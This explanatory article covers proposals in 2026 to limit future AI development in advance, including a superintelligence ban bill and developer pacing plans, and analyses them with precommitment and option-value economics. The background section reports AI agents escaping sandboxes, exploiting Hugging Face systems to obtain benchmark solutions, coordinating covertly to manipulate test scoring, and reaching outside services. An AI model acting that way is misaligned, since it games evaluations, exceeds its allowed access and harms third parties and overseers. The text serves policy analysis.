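# Irreversible limits on future AI development and how societies and developers commit to them

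## What it means to limit future AI in advance

Limiting future artificial intelligence (AI) in advance means deciding now that a certain kind of system will not be built, or will be built only slowly or under certain conditions, and trying to make that decision hard for later decision-makers to reverse. Those decision-makers may be a rival party, a new board of directors, or the same people under more pressure. Most AI rules instead apply to systems that already exist, and set out, for example, who may use a chatbot or what a developer must test before a release.

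In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill in the US Congress to permanently ban superintelligence. Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in most cognitive fields, though legal definitions vary. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and it remains in committee, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

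The companies that build the most capable AI systems want limits they can change. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on "evolving limits" to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for legal speed limits on AI that builds its own successors.

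Both camps accept that some AI should not be built under present conditions. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The camps disagree about whether anyone should be able to lift the limit later, and on what evidence. Sanders compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where easing off the gas is not enough. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His argument depends mostly on this claim about safety, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues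 for it. Altman had already said in September that OpenAI does not mean "stopping" when it says "pacing", as The Free Press Journal reported in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

### Models, weights and compute

All these proposals concern AI models. A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers start with arbitrary weights and have computers adjust them, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the outputs improve. This process is called training, and its first and usually largest phase is called pretraining. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on any suitable hardware.

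Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Regulators are interested in it because large training runs need buildings full of specialised chips, and because a developer can estimate the total before the run begins, while it is harder to predict what the finished model will be able to do.

Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. It differs from the barriers developers put around a model, such as monitoring or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment for tests). Those barriers matter most for agents, which are models that can take a series of actions on a computer instead of only answering like a plain chatbot.

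The last term is AI-automated AI research, the use of models to make better models by writing the code, running the experiments and checking the results. Each better model speeds up the research, so the next one arrives sooner. While people still choose the experiments and read the results, their pace limits how fast this cycle can run. In the extreme case, full recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor with no human involvement, which removes that limit. Governments would then have less time to intervene between one generation and the next. The process may reach a point of no return, after which governments could no longer restrain AI development even if they wanted to.

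### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2026, AI agents got out of their developers' control in documented cases, and developers began to warn that AI was taking over the work of improving AI. Each of these makes it risky to wait until future systems exist to decide on their limits.

The best-documented loss of control is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* relays the account reconstructed by Hugging Face's investigators. An agent driven by OpenAI models got from the sandbox to an outside machine, then entered Hugging Face's infrastructure through two flaws in its dataset-processing software, one that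 exposed credentials and another that let the agent run its own code. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside the company's systems. They believe the agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and went after those instead of solving the assigned problem.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages even though OpenAI had kept them separate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had worked together to manipulate the test's scoring; Hugging Face described their purpose slightly differently. Exame reported in *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) that the logs were huge and incomplete, and that METR used other AI agents to help read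 them.

The damage was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmarks. OpenAI, which had reduced the safeguards on its models for the test, called the episode a "warning shot". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarizes Amodei's view that more capable systems behaving the same way could do far greater harm. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero". Exame rightly treats that as a personal estimate, and adds that measuring containment failures doesn't give a rate for future catastrophes either. The break-in is good evidence that one leading developer could not reliably contain its own agents in the summer of 2026, but weak evidence about superintelligence.

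On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents. He alleges that the company told his investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public. He also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent left its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. He says OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack. OpenAI's reply, printed in CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, is that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The reply has some merit, since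 MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists three break-ins by Anthropic's models and one by a model of Meta's. Those incidents may help OpenAI defend itself, but they weaken the argument against limits on the whole industry.

The evidence on AI-automated research comes mostly from the developers. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention and called for "extreme caution", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Amodei thinks that today's AI cannot yet build its successor unaided but may be able to in the near future. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay, repeats Anthropic's own figure that its model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code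 merged into the company's systems. That figure measures who writes the code but not who decides what to try next, and AI would have to take over those decisions before it could improve itself without people. The companies also sell these models, and Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his warnings attract accusations of hype. Still, Anthropic has slowed its own work because of the concern. It put off pretraining its next model from November to January and, as Gangwar reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026), introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve future ones.

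### The vocabulary of binding

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them beforehand to ignore any order to release him. This is the standard example of precommitment, a step taken now that removes a later option, or makes it harder or less attractive to choose, so that a later decision-maker is less likely to choose it. People who use the story tend to forget that Ulysses's commitment was temporary, since the crew untied him once the ship was out of earshot.

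Lock-in is a state in which a rule, a technology or a distribution of power persists because changing it has become very hard or impossible. For example, once a country has built its tracks, trains and tunnels for one railway gauge, a better gauge is of little use to it. Someone who precommits wants some lock-in, but lock-in also happens without anyone intending it, and it preserves mistakes as well as good rules.

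An irreversible step is an action that is impossible to undo, or that would take more effort or sacrifice to undo than anyone would accept. Felling a three-hundred-year-old oak is irreversible, whereas someone who paints a fence the wrong colour can repaint it. Many actions fall somewhere between these two, because reversibility is a matter of degree.

Limits also differ in what their own terms provide about their ending:

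- A permanent limit has no expiry date and no stated condition for lifting it. A landowner might give a meadow to a village on the terms that nobody may ever build there.
- A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions hold. Nobody may drive alone until they have passed the test.
- An evolving limit is a ceiling that its makers intend to raise as safeguards or human abilities improve. A child's bedtime works like this: there is always one, and it gets later.

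A moratorium is a temporary halt, with or without a fixed end date, as when a government closes a fishery to let the stock recover. The categories can overlap, and one law can contain several. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently limit superintelligence and would pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. The pause is therefore both a moratorium and a conditional prohibition.

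### Two axes

Two questions sort nearly every proposal: what does it limit, and how hard would the limit be to undo?

A limit on future AI can apply to a capability, meaning what a system is able to do, whatever its size or purpose. It can apply to training compute, which is easier to measure than capability but only a rough guide to it. It can also apply to the speed of development, delaying advances without ruling any out. Finally, it can apply to a use. For example, a rule that no AI may order the launch of a nuclear weapon would forbid that use without banning any model.

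The second axis runs from company policy through contract, statute and treaty to physical or technical change. A company can drop its own policy whenever its leaders choose. In *our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but it does not promise to keep them the same. A contract adds a second party, who can refuse to release the company or claim damages. A statute binds a company whether or not it agrees, until the legislature repeals it, and some legal designs make repeal harder than for an ordinary law, which is called entrenchment. Courts can also turn a general statute into a specific limit. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and OpenAI could not lift such an order by itself.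 A treaty adds other governments. A physical or technical change stays in place even if people change their minds. If a chip lacks some function, for example, someone has to build a new chip to provide it.

The main proposals and measures of late 2026 fall out as follows.

| Proposal or measure | What it limits | Instrument | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Capability | Statute (proposed) | Permanent limit |
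| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | Development of the most advanced systems | Statute (proposed) | Conditional prohibition |
| OpenAI's ceilings on superintelligence | Capability | Shared industry standard; no enforcer named | Evolving limit |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Speed | Company policy | Short moratorium for each new frontier model |
| Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | Speed | Statute (proposed) | Moratorium for each new model, which an agency could extend |

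OpenAI's row is the hardest to fill in. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman do not specify who would check that developers comply or what would happen if one did not. Until someone settles those questions, their proposal has a clear place on the first axis but almost none on the second.

Calling a limit "permanent" has little bearing on where it falls on the second axis. A company could announce a permanent limit in a blog post and delete the post months later. Congress could pass a permanent ban by ordinary statute, and a later Congress could repeal it the same way. A conditional prohibition in a treaty among the main AI powers might well outlast both. This ranking of announcements, statutes and treaties is only rough, since many treaties let a member leave on a few months' notice, while a divided legislature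 can take decades to repeal a law that hardly anyone still defends.

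## Why a decision-maker would bind its own later choices

Economists have described three situations in which a decision-maker can gain by giving up an option early, even though keeping options open usually seems wiser because it lets them pick the better one later. The decision-maker's preferences may shift as a temptation gets near, other people may act on what they expect the decision-maker to do, or a rival may change course because of the commitment itself. This research was about savings, floods and house sales, so extending its results to AI is an inference, and it holds better in some cases than in others.

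### Temptation that grows as it gets closer

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person who makes the best spending plan he can will generally depart from it if he is free to reconsider it later, even when his income and wants turn out just as he expected. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the planner will no longer prefer today's best plan when the time comes to carry it out.

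The cause is how people discount the future, meaning how much less weight they give to a later benefit or harm than to a present one. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne next 26 September. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, he gives the champagne the same weight in March as in August, but if he weighs it by how far off it is, the weight grows as the day approaches.

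A developer with a dangerous system could face the same shift. Suppose deploying the system at time 1 brings an immediate gain of 10 and an expected loss of 16 at time 2. (Expected loss is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 160 is an expected loss of 16.) The developer counts all future gains and losses at half their value. At time 0, both the gain and the loss are in the future, so deploying is worth 5 − 8 = −3, and the developer plans not to deploy. At time 1, the gain is immediate and counts in full, while the loss still counts at half. Deploying is now worth 10 − 8 = +2, so the developer goes ahead, even though it has learned nothing new.

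A penalty above 2, fixed at time 0 and due on deployment, makes the developer keep to its plan. With a penalty of 3, deploying at time 1 is worth 10 − 8 − 3 = −1, so the developer holds back and never pays. Strotz observes that people will often pay for arrangements like this, and the developer at time 0 should be willing to give up anything less than 3 to get one. If the penalty fell due at time 2 instead, the developer would give it half weight when deciding, so it would have to exceed 4. For the same reason, a fine that a company pays only after years of litigation has to be larger than one it pays on launch day.

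Impatience alone does not cause the reversal. Strotz proved that plans stay consistent if the planner discounts at a constant rate, meaning that each further step into the future multiplies the weight by the same factor k. Deploying is then worth k × (10 − 16k) at time 0 and 10 − 16k at time 1, and these two values always have the same sign.

| How the developer weighs the future | Value of deploying, seen from time 0 | Seen from time 1 |
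|---|---|---|
| Everything later than the present counts half | 5 − 8 = −3 | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| The weight halves with each further step | 5 − 4 = +1 | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| No discounting | 10 − 16 = −6 | 10 − 16 = −6 |

The developer in the middle row is very impatient, but it has no reason to bind itself because it wants to deploy from the start. The same is true of a company that ignores harm to outsiders. Any limits on such companies have to come from outside.

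Commercial pressure is the obvious counterpart to the top row, because revenue starts at launch and much of the possible harm comes later. Strotz also noticed that people prefer to put off sacrifices. They resolve to start saving next month, and the US Army used to attract volunteers by giving them a furlough before serving. Developers may likewise find it fairly easy to endorse limits on systems that nobody can build yet. That makes an early agreement easier to reach, but reaching one is little evidence that they will keep it.

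Someone who cannot bind himself can still use what Strotz calls consistent planning. He rules out every plan he knows he will abandon and picks the best of the rest. A developer that expects to give in and release a system once it is trained could decide not to train it. This is one argument for limiting training instead of waiting until release.

### Plans that other people rely on

A planner whose preferences never shift can have the same problem. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build houses. Once houses are there, however, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, the government protects them, and everyone ends up with an expensive result that the government never wanted. A law against building there prevents this, but merely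 announcing that there will be no dams doesn't, because nobody believes it.

In their model, S is social welfare, x₁ and x₂ are what people do in periods 1 and 2, and π₂ is the government's policy in period 2. People choose x₁ partly according to the π₂ they expect. A government that settles its policy at the outset takes that influence into account. By period 2, however, x₁ is history, and a government that picks the best policy from there leaves out this term:

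(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

Choosing the best policy at each moment gives the best overall result only if expected policy has no effect on people's early decisions, or if those decisions have no net effect on welfare, counting both their direct effect and their effect through what people do next. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in this model is not short-sighted, since it takes the whole future into account every time it decides. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) points out that the surprise was to find that this way of choosing can fall short even in a society of identical households, where interests do not clash.

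A government that promises to ban a dangerous kind of AI once it becomes feasible is in much the same position. If investors doubt the promise, they fund the data centres and research needed to build the system, and other businesses plan around it. By the time the system is nearly ready, a ban would destroy jobs and savings that were not at stake earlier. A government that weighs those losses honestly may then settle for light regulation, as the investors expected. If they had believed the promise, they would have invested elsewhere and the ban would have cost little. This is probably the best economic argument for legislating before the capability exists.

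The reasoning behind the flood-plain argument also applies to patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but that would discourage future inventors, so governments commit to respecting patents. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment because they feared future price controls. An AI developer could similarly argue that vague threats of prohibition may deter investment in useful systems as well as dangerous ones. The flood-plain argument therefore favours bans with a clear and narrow scope.

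Sunk investment can also affect judgement. The government in the flood-plain case still sees the facts correctly, but the people who assess a finished AI system may have spent years building it, and may own shares whose value depends on its release. They could come to believe that the expected loss is 8 when it is 16. Kydland and Prescott's theory doesn't cover this kind of error. *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), by the social theorist Jon Elster, comes closer. It lists passion, changes of preference and two varieties of time inconsistency among the things people bind themselves against.

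### Commitments aimed at a rival

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people bind themselves to influence others. In an example from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept that price. Schelling concludes that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself.

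The tactic works only if the other side knows about it. A secret bet would leave the buyer with less freedom and no advantage. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), which reprints the essay, adds the case of an old English law that made it a grave offence to pay off pirates on the coast. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who dare not pay, though the law seems cruel to the victims.

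An AI developer with a rival close behind fears that the rival will overtake it if it stops. Schelling's reasoning favors a commitment that makes restraint the rival's best choice over an unconditional promise to stop, which might even encourage the rival by making the lead easier to take. For example, a government could bind itself to halt for as long as the other side halts, and to impose costly sanctions if the other side resumes. The sanctions would be a threat in Schelling's sense, an act that would hurt both sides and that nobody would want to carry out once it had failed to deter. He therefore advises leaving the threatener as little discretion as possible and tying the threat to visible actions, such as carrying weapons rather than using them. For AI, the obvious choice is a large training run. He also suggests splitting one large threat into a series of small ones, so that the rival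 can learn from the first few violations whether the threatener will follow through.

The same tactic can commit people to a race. If the leaders of two countries each promise their public that they will build superintelligence first, neither can slow down without humiliation. Schelling warns about this kind of deadlock, in which two parties bind themselves to incompatible positions before either learns of the other's commitment. He adds that public opinion may tie a democratic government and a totalitarian one to different degrees, so one rival may be able to make more credible commitments than the other.

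### Weakness or learning

*Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) opens with a question the political economist Krzysztof Pelc asks his students, which is how Ulysses's shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him up or the one who begs for release. The question is hard to answer for any limit on AI, because a later decision-maker who wants to lift the limit may have lost resolve or may have learned something.

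A decision-maker drifts when its weights or judgement change in a way that new evidence doesn't explain, and learns when they change in a way it would earlier have accepted after seeing the same evidence. The developer in the worked example drifts, because the loss is still 16 at time 1 and only its weight relative to the gain has changed. If better safeguards had instead reduced the expected loss to 6, deploying would be worth 5 − 3 = +2 even by the weights of time 0. The earlier developer would then approve, but an outright prohibition would block deployment in this case as well as in the case of drift.

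A penalty of the right size can do better. By the standards of time 0, deploying makes sense whenever the expected loss is below 10. With a penalty of 5, the developer at time 1 will deploy only if 10 − 5 exceeds half the loss, which also means a loss below 10. The later developer therefore applies the earlier developer's standard, although it incurs the penalty even when deploying is justified. This works only if the later estimate of the loss is unbiased. A developer that has convinced itself the loss is 8 when it is really 16 calculates 10 − 4 − 5 = +1, and deploys. When judgement is distorted, the size of the penalty matters less than who makes the estimate and whether someone without a stake wrote down the test beforehand.

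People whose judgment is drifting tend to believe they are learning. Homer's Sirens promise that whoever listens will sail on wiser. Ulysses could disregard this promise because Circe had warned him what the song would do, and because the danger would end at a known point on the voyage. Nobody can give AI developers such a reliable forecast. If a company announces next year that its new safety tests justify lifting a limit, outsiders will need to know whether it chose those tests before or after seeing the results.

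Strotz considers it rational to drop yesterday's plan if it is no longer the best one today, and also rational to try to restrict tomorrow's choices. He does not assume that the earlier self is right. He compares a person's successive selves to brothers in a family where the eldest controls the estate until he dies and the next takes over. No neutral rule determines which brother's wishes should count. The comparison is almost literal for a limit meant to last for generations, because it will bind people who did not choose it, and this raises the question of what rights those people have.

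### Binding oneself and binding others

Elster made the story of Ulysses central to his work. *The odyssey of Jon Elster* (O'Leary, 1987) describes his early account of self-binding, in which an imperfectly rational person foresees his own weakness and takes precautions. Many writers have applied this idea to whole societies, saying that a people adopts a constitution to protect itself against its own predictable mistakes. Elster revises that view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), where he now thinks that societies mostly bind other people. The majority that writes a constitution may be restricting its opponents or successors, and calling this "self-binding" hides the fact that others are being bound.

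Elster quotes an early version of the older view from Spinoza, who admired the Persians for laws that even their kings could not repeal and cited chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. The chapter fits Elster's doubts better. Officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to sign a thirty-day ban on praying to anyone but the king, knowing that Daniel will break it. Darius regrets the decree as soon as he sees its purpose, but he cannot repeal it, and Daniel is thrown to the lions.

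Elster's point applies to most current proposals on AI. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill do not build AI systems, and their ban would bind companies that do. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would cover both OpenAI and its competitors, including any that might otherwise overtake it. Ulysses and his crew also all accepted Circe's warning before he was bound, whereas legislators and researchers disagree today about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Those who lose a vote on limits would therefore be overruled because of a disagreement rather than a weakness of will.

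Supporters of a ban can answer that most laws bind other people and are still justified. A speed limit, for example, can be justified without claiming that drivers are restraining their future selves. On this view, a ban on superintelligence is justified if it prevents enough harm, and its supporters should argue for it on those grounds. That seems right, but supporters who rely on this argument give up the special authority that comes from consent.

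But some powerful groups do bind themselves. Kydland and Prescott describe a working-class majority that adopts a constitution forbidding it to seize the wealth of capitalists. The workers gain because people who expect to keep their savings invest more, which raises wages. For AI, mutual restraint is probably the more relevant case. Schelling recalls that ancient rulers exchanged hostages to secure agreements when they did not trust each other. Each ruler agreed to be bound only because the other was bound too. A developer willing to slow down if its rivals did has the same reason to accept a common rule. Elster's objection is much weaker against such a rule than against one that a majority imposes on an industry, though people outside the agreement may still object to its terms.

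### When precommitment helps

Precommitment helps most when the decision-maker can foresee the temptation, expects to learn little before it arrives, and can bind itself in a way that it cannot easily undo later.

It is easy to predict that companies will want revenue from advanced AI and that governments will fear falling behind, but harder to predict how strong these temptations will be. If launching the system in the example brings in 14 instead of 10, deploying at time 1 is worth 14 − 8 = +6, and a penalty of 3 no longer prevents it. Deploying would still be a mistake by the weights of time 0, at 7 − 8 = −1. A penalty therefore needs to be well above the expected net gain from deploying, particularly in an industry whose revenues have grown faster than most people expected.

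The case for binding is weaker when decision-makers expect to learn more later. Strotz thought uncertainty was the main reason people don't bind themselves more often, because they also value keeping their options open. Researchers may learn a great deal in the next few years about whether people can control highly capable systems, but they are much less likely to find that a company can judge its own product impartially. It therefore makes sense to bind the procedure more tightly than the outcome, by fixing early who may lift a limit and on what evidence. This favours conditional prohibitions over permanent limits. People who expect commercial or military pressure to corrupt any such procedure will still prefer a permanent limit, and the two sides disagree largely about whether that will happen.

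According to Elster, a decision-maker can bind itself by removing an option, penalizing it, delaying access to it, or staying ignorant that it exists. Kydland and Prescott suggest a delay for economic policy, with new rules taking effect two years after Congress sets them. Legislators would then decide at time 0 in the worked example, when the gain and the loss are both still distant. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help improve future ones is much shorter, and the commercial pressure will be about the same on the fifteenth day as on the first. Kydland and Prescott would also allow faster changes in an emergency. In AI, that exception could make the rule ineffective, because a rival's breakthrough is likely to look like an emergency.

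A commitment that depends on another party fails if that party agrees to cancel it. In Schelling's house sale, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. Betting with many people is safer, since the seller would have to find and pay all of them. A company policy has no third party, so only the company's reputation gives it a reason to keep the policy, and that works only if outsiders can see both the promise and the breach.

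Finally, people can escape a commitment by reinterpreting it, and two pieces of Schelling's advice on this point can conflict. He says that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle, because people can ask why a figure such as $2.07½ an hour should not be a few cents more or less. He also wants the limits behind a threat to be objective, so that nobody can argue about whether the other side has crossed them. A ban on superintelligence rests on a principle, but developers and regulators could argue for years about whether it covers a given system. A compute threshold settles that argument, but each new government will have some reason to adjust the number.

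## How irreversibility changes the value of waiting

The developer in the deployment example knew its expected loss from the start. Governments deciding about superintelligence know far less, though they can expect to know more in a few years. If building a system is irreversible, the chance to learn more is a reason to wait, even when building it looks worthwhile on today's evidence.

Economists first worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible choice by studying wilderness. A government that puts off damming a valley can still build the dam later, but it cannot get the old valley back once the dam is built. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea that a comparison of expected benefits undervalues waiting because it leaves out the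 chance to use information that arrives later. Economists call the missing amount option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from related ideas in finance.

### The formula and a first example

Let v be the net value of building a system, counting everyone's gains and losses. This value is uncertain today and may turn out to be positive or negative. Not building is worth 0. E[ ] is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and max( , ) is the larger of two numbers.

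- Someone who must decide now, once and for all, can get max(E[v], 0).
- Someone who learns v before deciding can get E[max(v, 0)].

If waiting loses nothing, learning the net value v of a commitment before deciding is never worse than deciding now. It is strictly better whenever v could be either positive or negative, because the information might then change the decision. The option value is the difference in expected value between learning first and deciding now.

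Suppose building yields a gain of 100 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.05. Building now has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45, so a decision-maker who must choose today would build. A decision-maker who could first learn which outcome would occur, without losing anything by waiting, would build only in the good case, for an expected value of 95. The option value of waiting is the difference, 50, which equals the expected loss that the information avoids.

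Waiting usually reduces the benefits of building, so suppose that a delay of one period cuts the good outcome from 100 to 90. Waiting, learning the truth and then building only in the good case is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. That is almost twice the value of building now, while a permanent ban is worth 0. If the decision-maker waits, learns nothing and builds anyway, the value is 85.5 − 50 = 35.5, which is less than that of building now. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, accordingly treats the opportunity to learn as a third requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A pause is useful only if people learn something or something else improves in the meantime.

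The advantage of waiting in this example is quite robust:

- Delay could cut the good outcome to 48, less than half its original value, and waiting would still beat building now.
- The information can be poor. If a test caught only one bad system in five and never rejected a good one, waiting would be worth 85.5 − 40 = 45.5, still slightly more than building now.
- The bad case can be much less likely. Building now wins only if its probability is below about 1%.

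The case for waiting depends on the assumption that building cannot be undone. If operators could shut a bad system down after a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, building now would be worth 95 − 5 = 90, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting is the better choice only if the loss would exceed 190. People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait, because some trust the off switch to limit the loss and others don't.

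### When a temporary limit may not hold

If the probability of the bad case rises to 0.2, building now is worth 80 − 200 = −120, so nobody should do it. Waiting and learning is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, and a permanent ban is still worth 0. On these numbers, even a pessimist should prefer a temporary limit to a permanent one, because there is a four-in-five chance that the system will be worth having.

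This assumes that the limit holds until the information arrives, and that the decision-maker then acts on it. Suppose instead that with probability q the limit fails and someone builds the system regardless. It might be a rival, or a government that gives in to commercial pressure and ignores what it has learned. Building blind after the delay is worth 72 − 200 = −128, so the temporary limit as a whole is worth

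(1 − q) × 72 + q × (−128) = 72 − 200q

A permanent ban that never fails is better once q exceeds 0.36. That threshold depends heavily on how likely the bad case is.

| Probability of the bad case | Build now | Wait, learn, then decide | Failure probability above which a permanent ban is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 85.5 | None |
| 0.1 | −10 | 81 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | −120 | 72 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | −450 | 45 | 0.09 |

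The size of the catastrophe affects the value of waiting only if the temporary limit can fail, because a decision-maker who waits and learns under a limit that is certain to hold never suffers the loss. When the limit can fail, the effect is large. With a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, a permanent ban beats the temporary limit as soon as q exceeds 0.036.

The comparison so far assumes that the ban never fails, which favors the ban. If the ban fails with probability r, and someone then builds the system blind, the ban's expected value is −128r. A one-in-ten chance of failure raises the threshold for q from 0.36 to about 0.42. If the two limits are equally likely to fail, the temporary one is better unless failure is certain, because it leads to the good outcome whenever it holds.

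So a supporter of permanence who accepts this framework has to show that a permanent ban would fail less often than a temporary one. There is some reason to think so, because a known end date encourages investors to build for that date, which brings back the flood-plain problem. But a ban that a later Congress can repeal is in practice a temporary limit with no scheduled review of the evidence.

### Limits that are hard to lift

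A limit can fail in the opposite way too, by staying in force after the evidence has turned in favour of building. In the example with a bad case of 0.05, suppose there is some chance that nobody lifts the limit after good news. If that chance is above about 47%, building now is better than waiting. (With a bad case of 0.2 it makes no difference to that choice, since building now is worse than never building.)

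Climate economists have studied this problem for decades, because both pollution and the measures against it can be hard to undo. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) describes how a government that expects to learn more may have conflicting reasons to emit less now, in case the damage is permanent, and to spend less on pollution controls now, in case the money turns out to be wasted.

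*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives a numerical example in which the savings from waiting barely exceed the added damage. A policy that ends emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. At today's estimate of $20 of damage per ton each year, the policy prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting it. But in ten years the government will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely, and at $10 the policy isn't worth its cost. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in damage, so it is better than adopting the policy now by $87 million.

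Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, which makes the damage harder to undo, adopting the policy now is worth $162 million more than waiting. If the decay rate stays at 2% but the uncertainty is wider, with a true damage figure of either $0 or $40, waiting is worth $506 million more than adopting now. This second result depends only on the low-damage case, where society would regret having paid for the policy. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". In the AI example, the irreversible act is building, so waiting avoids regret in the bad case instead.

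Pindyck also considers a government that can recover part of the policy's cost by reversing it. If it can recover 90% in year ten, adopting the policy now is worth $98 million more than waiting. The two options are equal in value if it can recover about 75%. For AI, this means that an early limit is easier to justify if it is easy to lift later. That conflicts with precommitment, because anything that makes it harder for a later government to abandon the limit also makes a mistaken limit harder to correct. A conditional prohibition is meant to resolve this conflict by letting a government lift the limit easily in response to evidence but not pressure.

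The sunk costs of an AI limit are probably smaller, in proportion, than those of scrapping a power station, because a company can use the chips it bought for training to serve customers with existing models. Politics may be the bigger obstacle to lifting a limit. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, counts political inflexibility together with sunk costs as a reason for weaker environmental policy, and notes that the two often outweigh the irreversibility of the damage. An agency set up to enforce a ban will have staff and allies who prefer to keep it, and legislators may not want to be the ones who lifted it.

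The climate work also suggests that "irreversible, therefore wait" does not hold as a general rule. Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming fails to meet known conditions that guarantee the rule. In their empirical model with learning, for most parameter values, countries should cut emissions *less* today if they expect better information later. The likely reason is that a country that gets bad news can still cut harder later. Irreversibility affects today's choice only if the country would then wish it could undo past emissions. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* finds that a temporary carbon tax may do better than a permanent one, which is at least consistent with this.

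Arrow and Fisher's result is strongest for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions need changing when development can stop at any level in between. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect is more general than many economists think, but also identifies cases where it fails. AI development resembles the emissions case as long as each new model is only slightly more capable than the last and developers can withdraw it, but it would resemble the dam if a particular system were impossible to withdraw. Identifying which steps are irreversible requires evidence about the systems themselves and can't be done with a formula.

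### What delay costs for good

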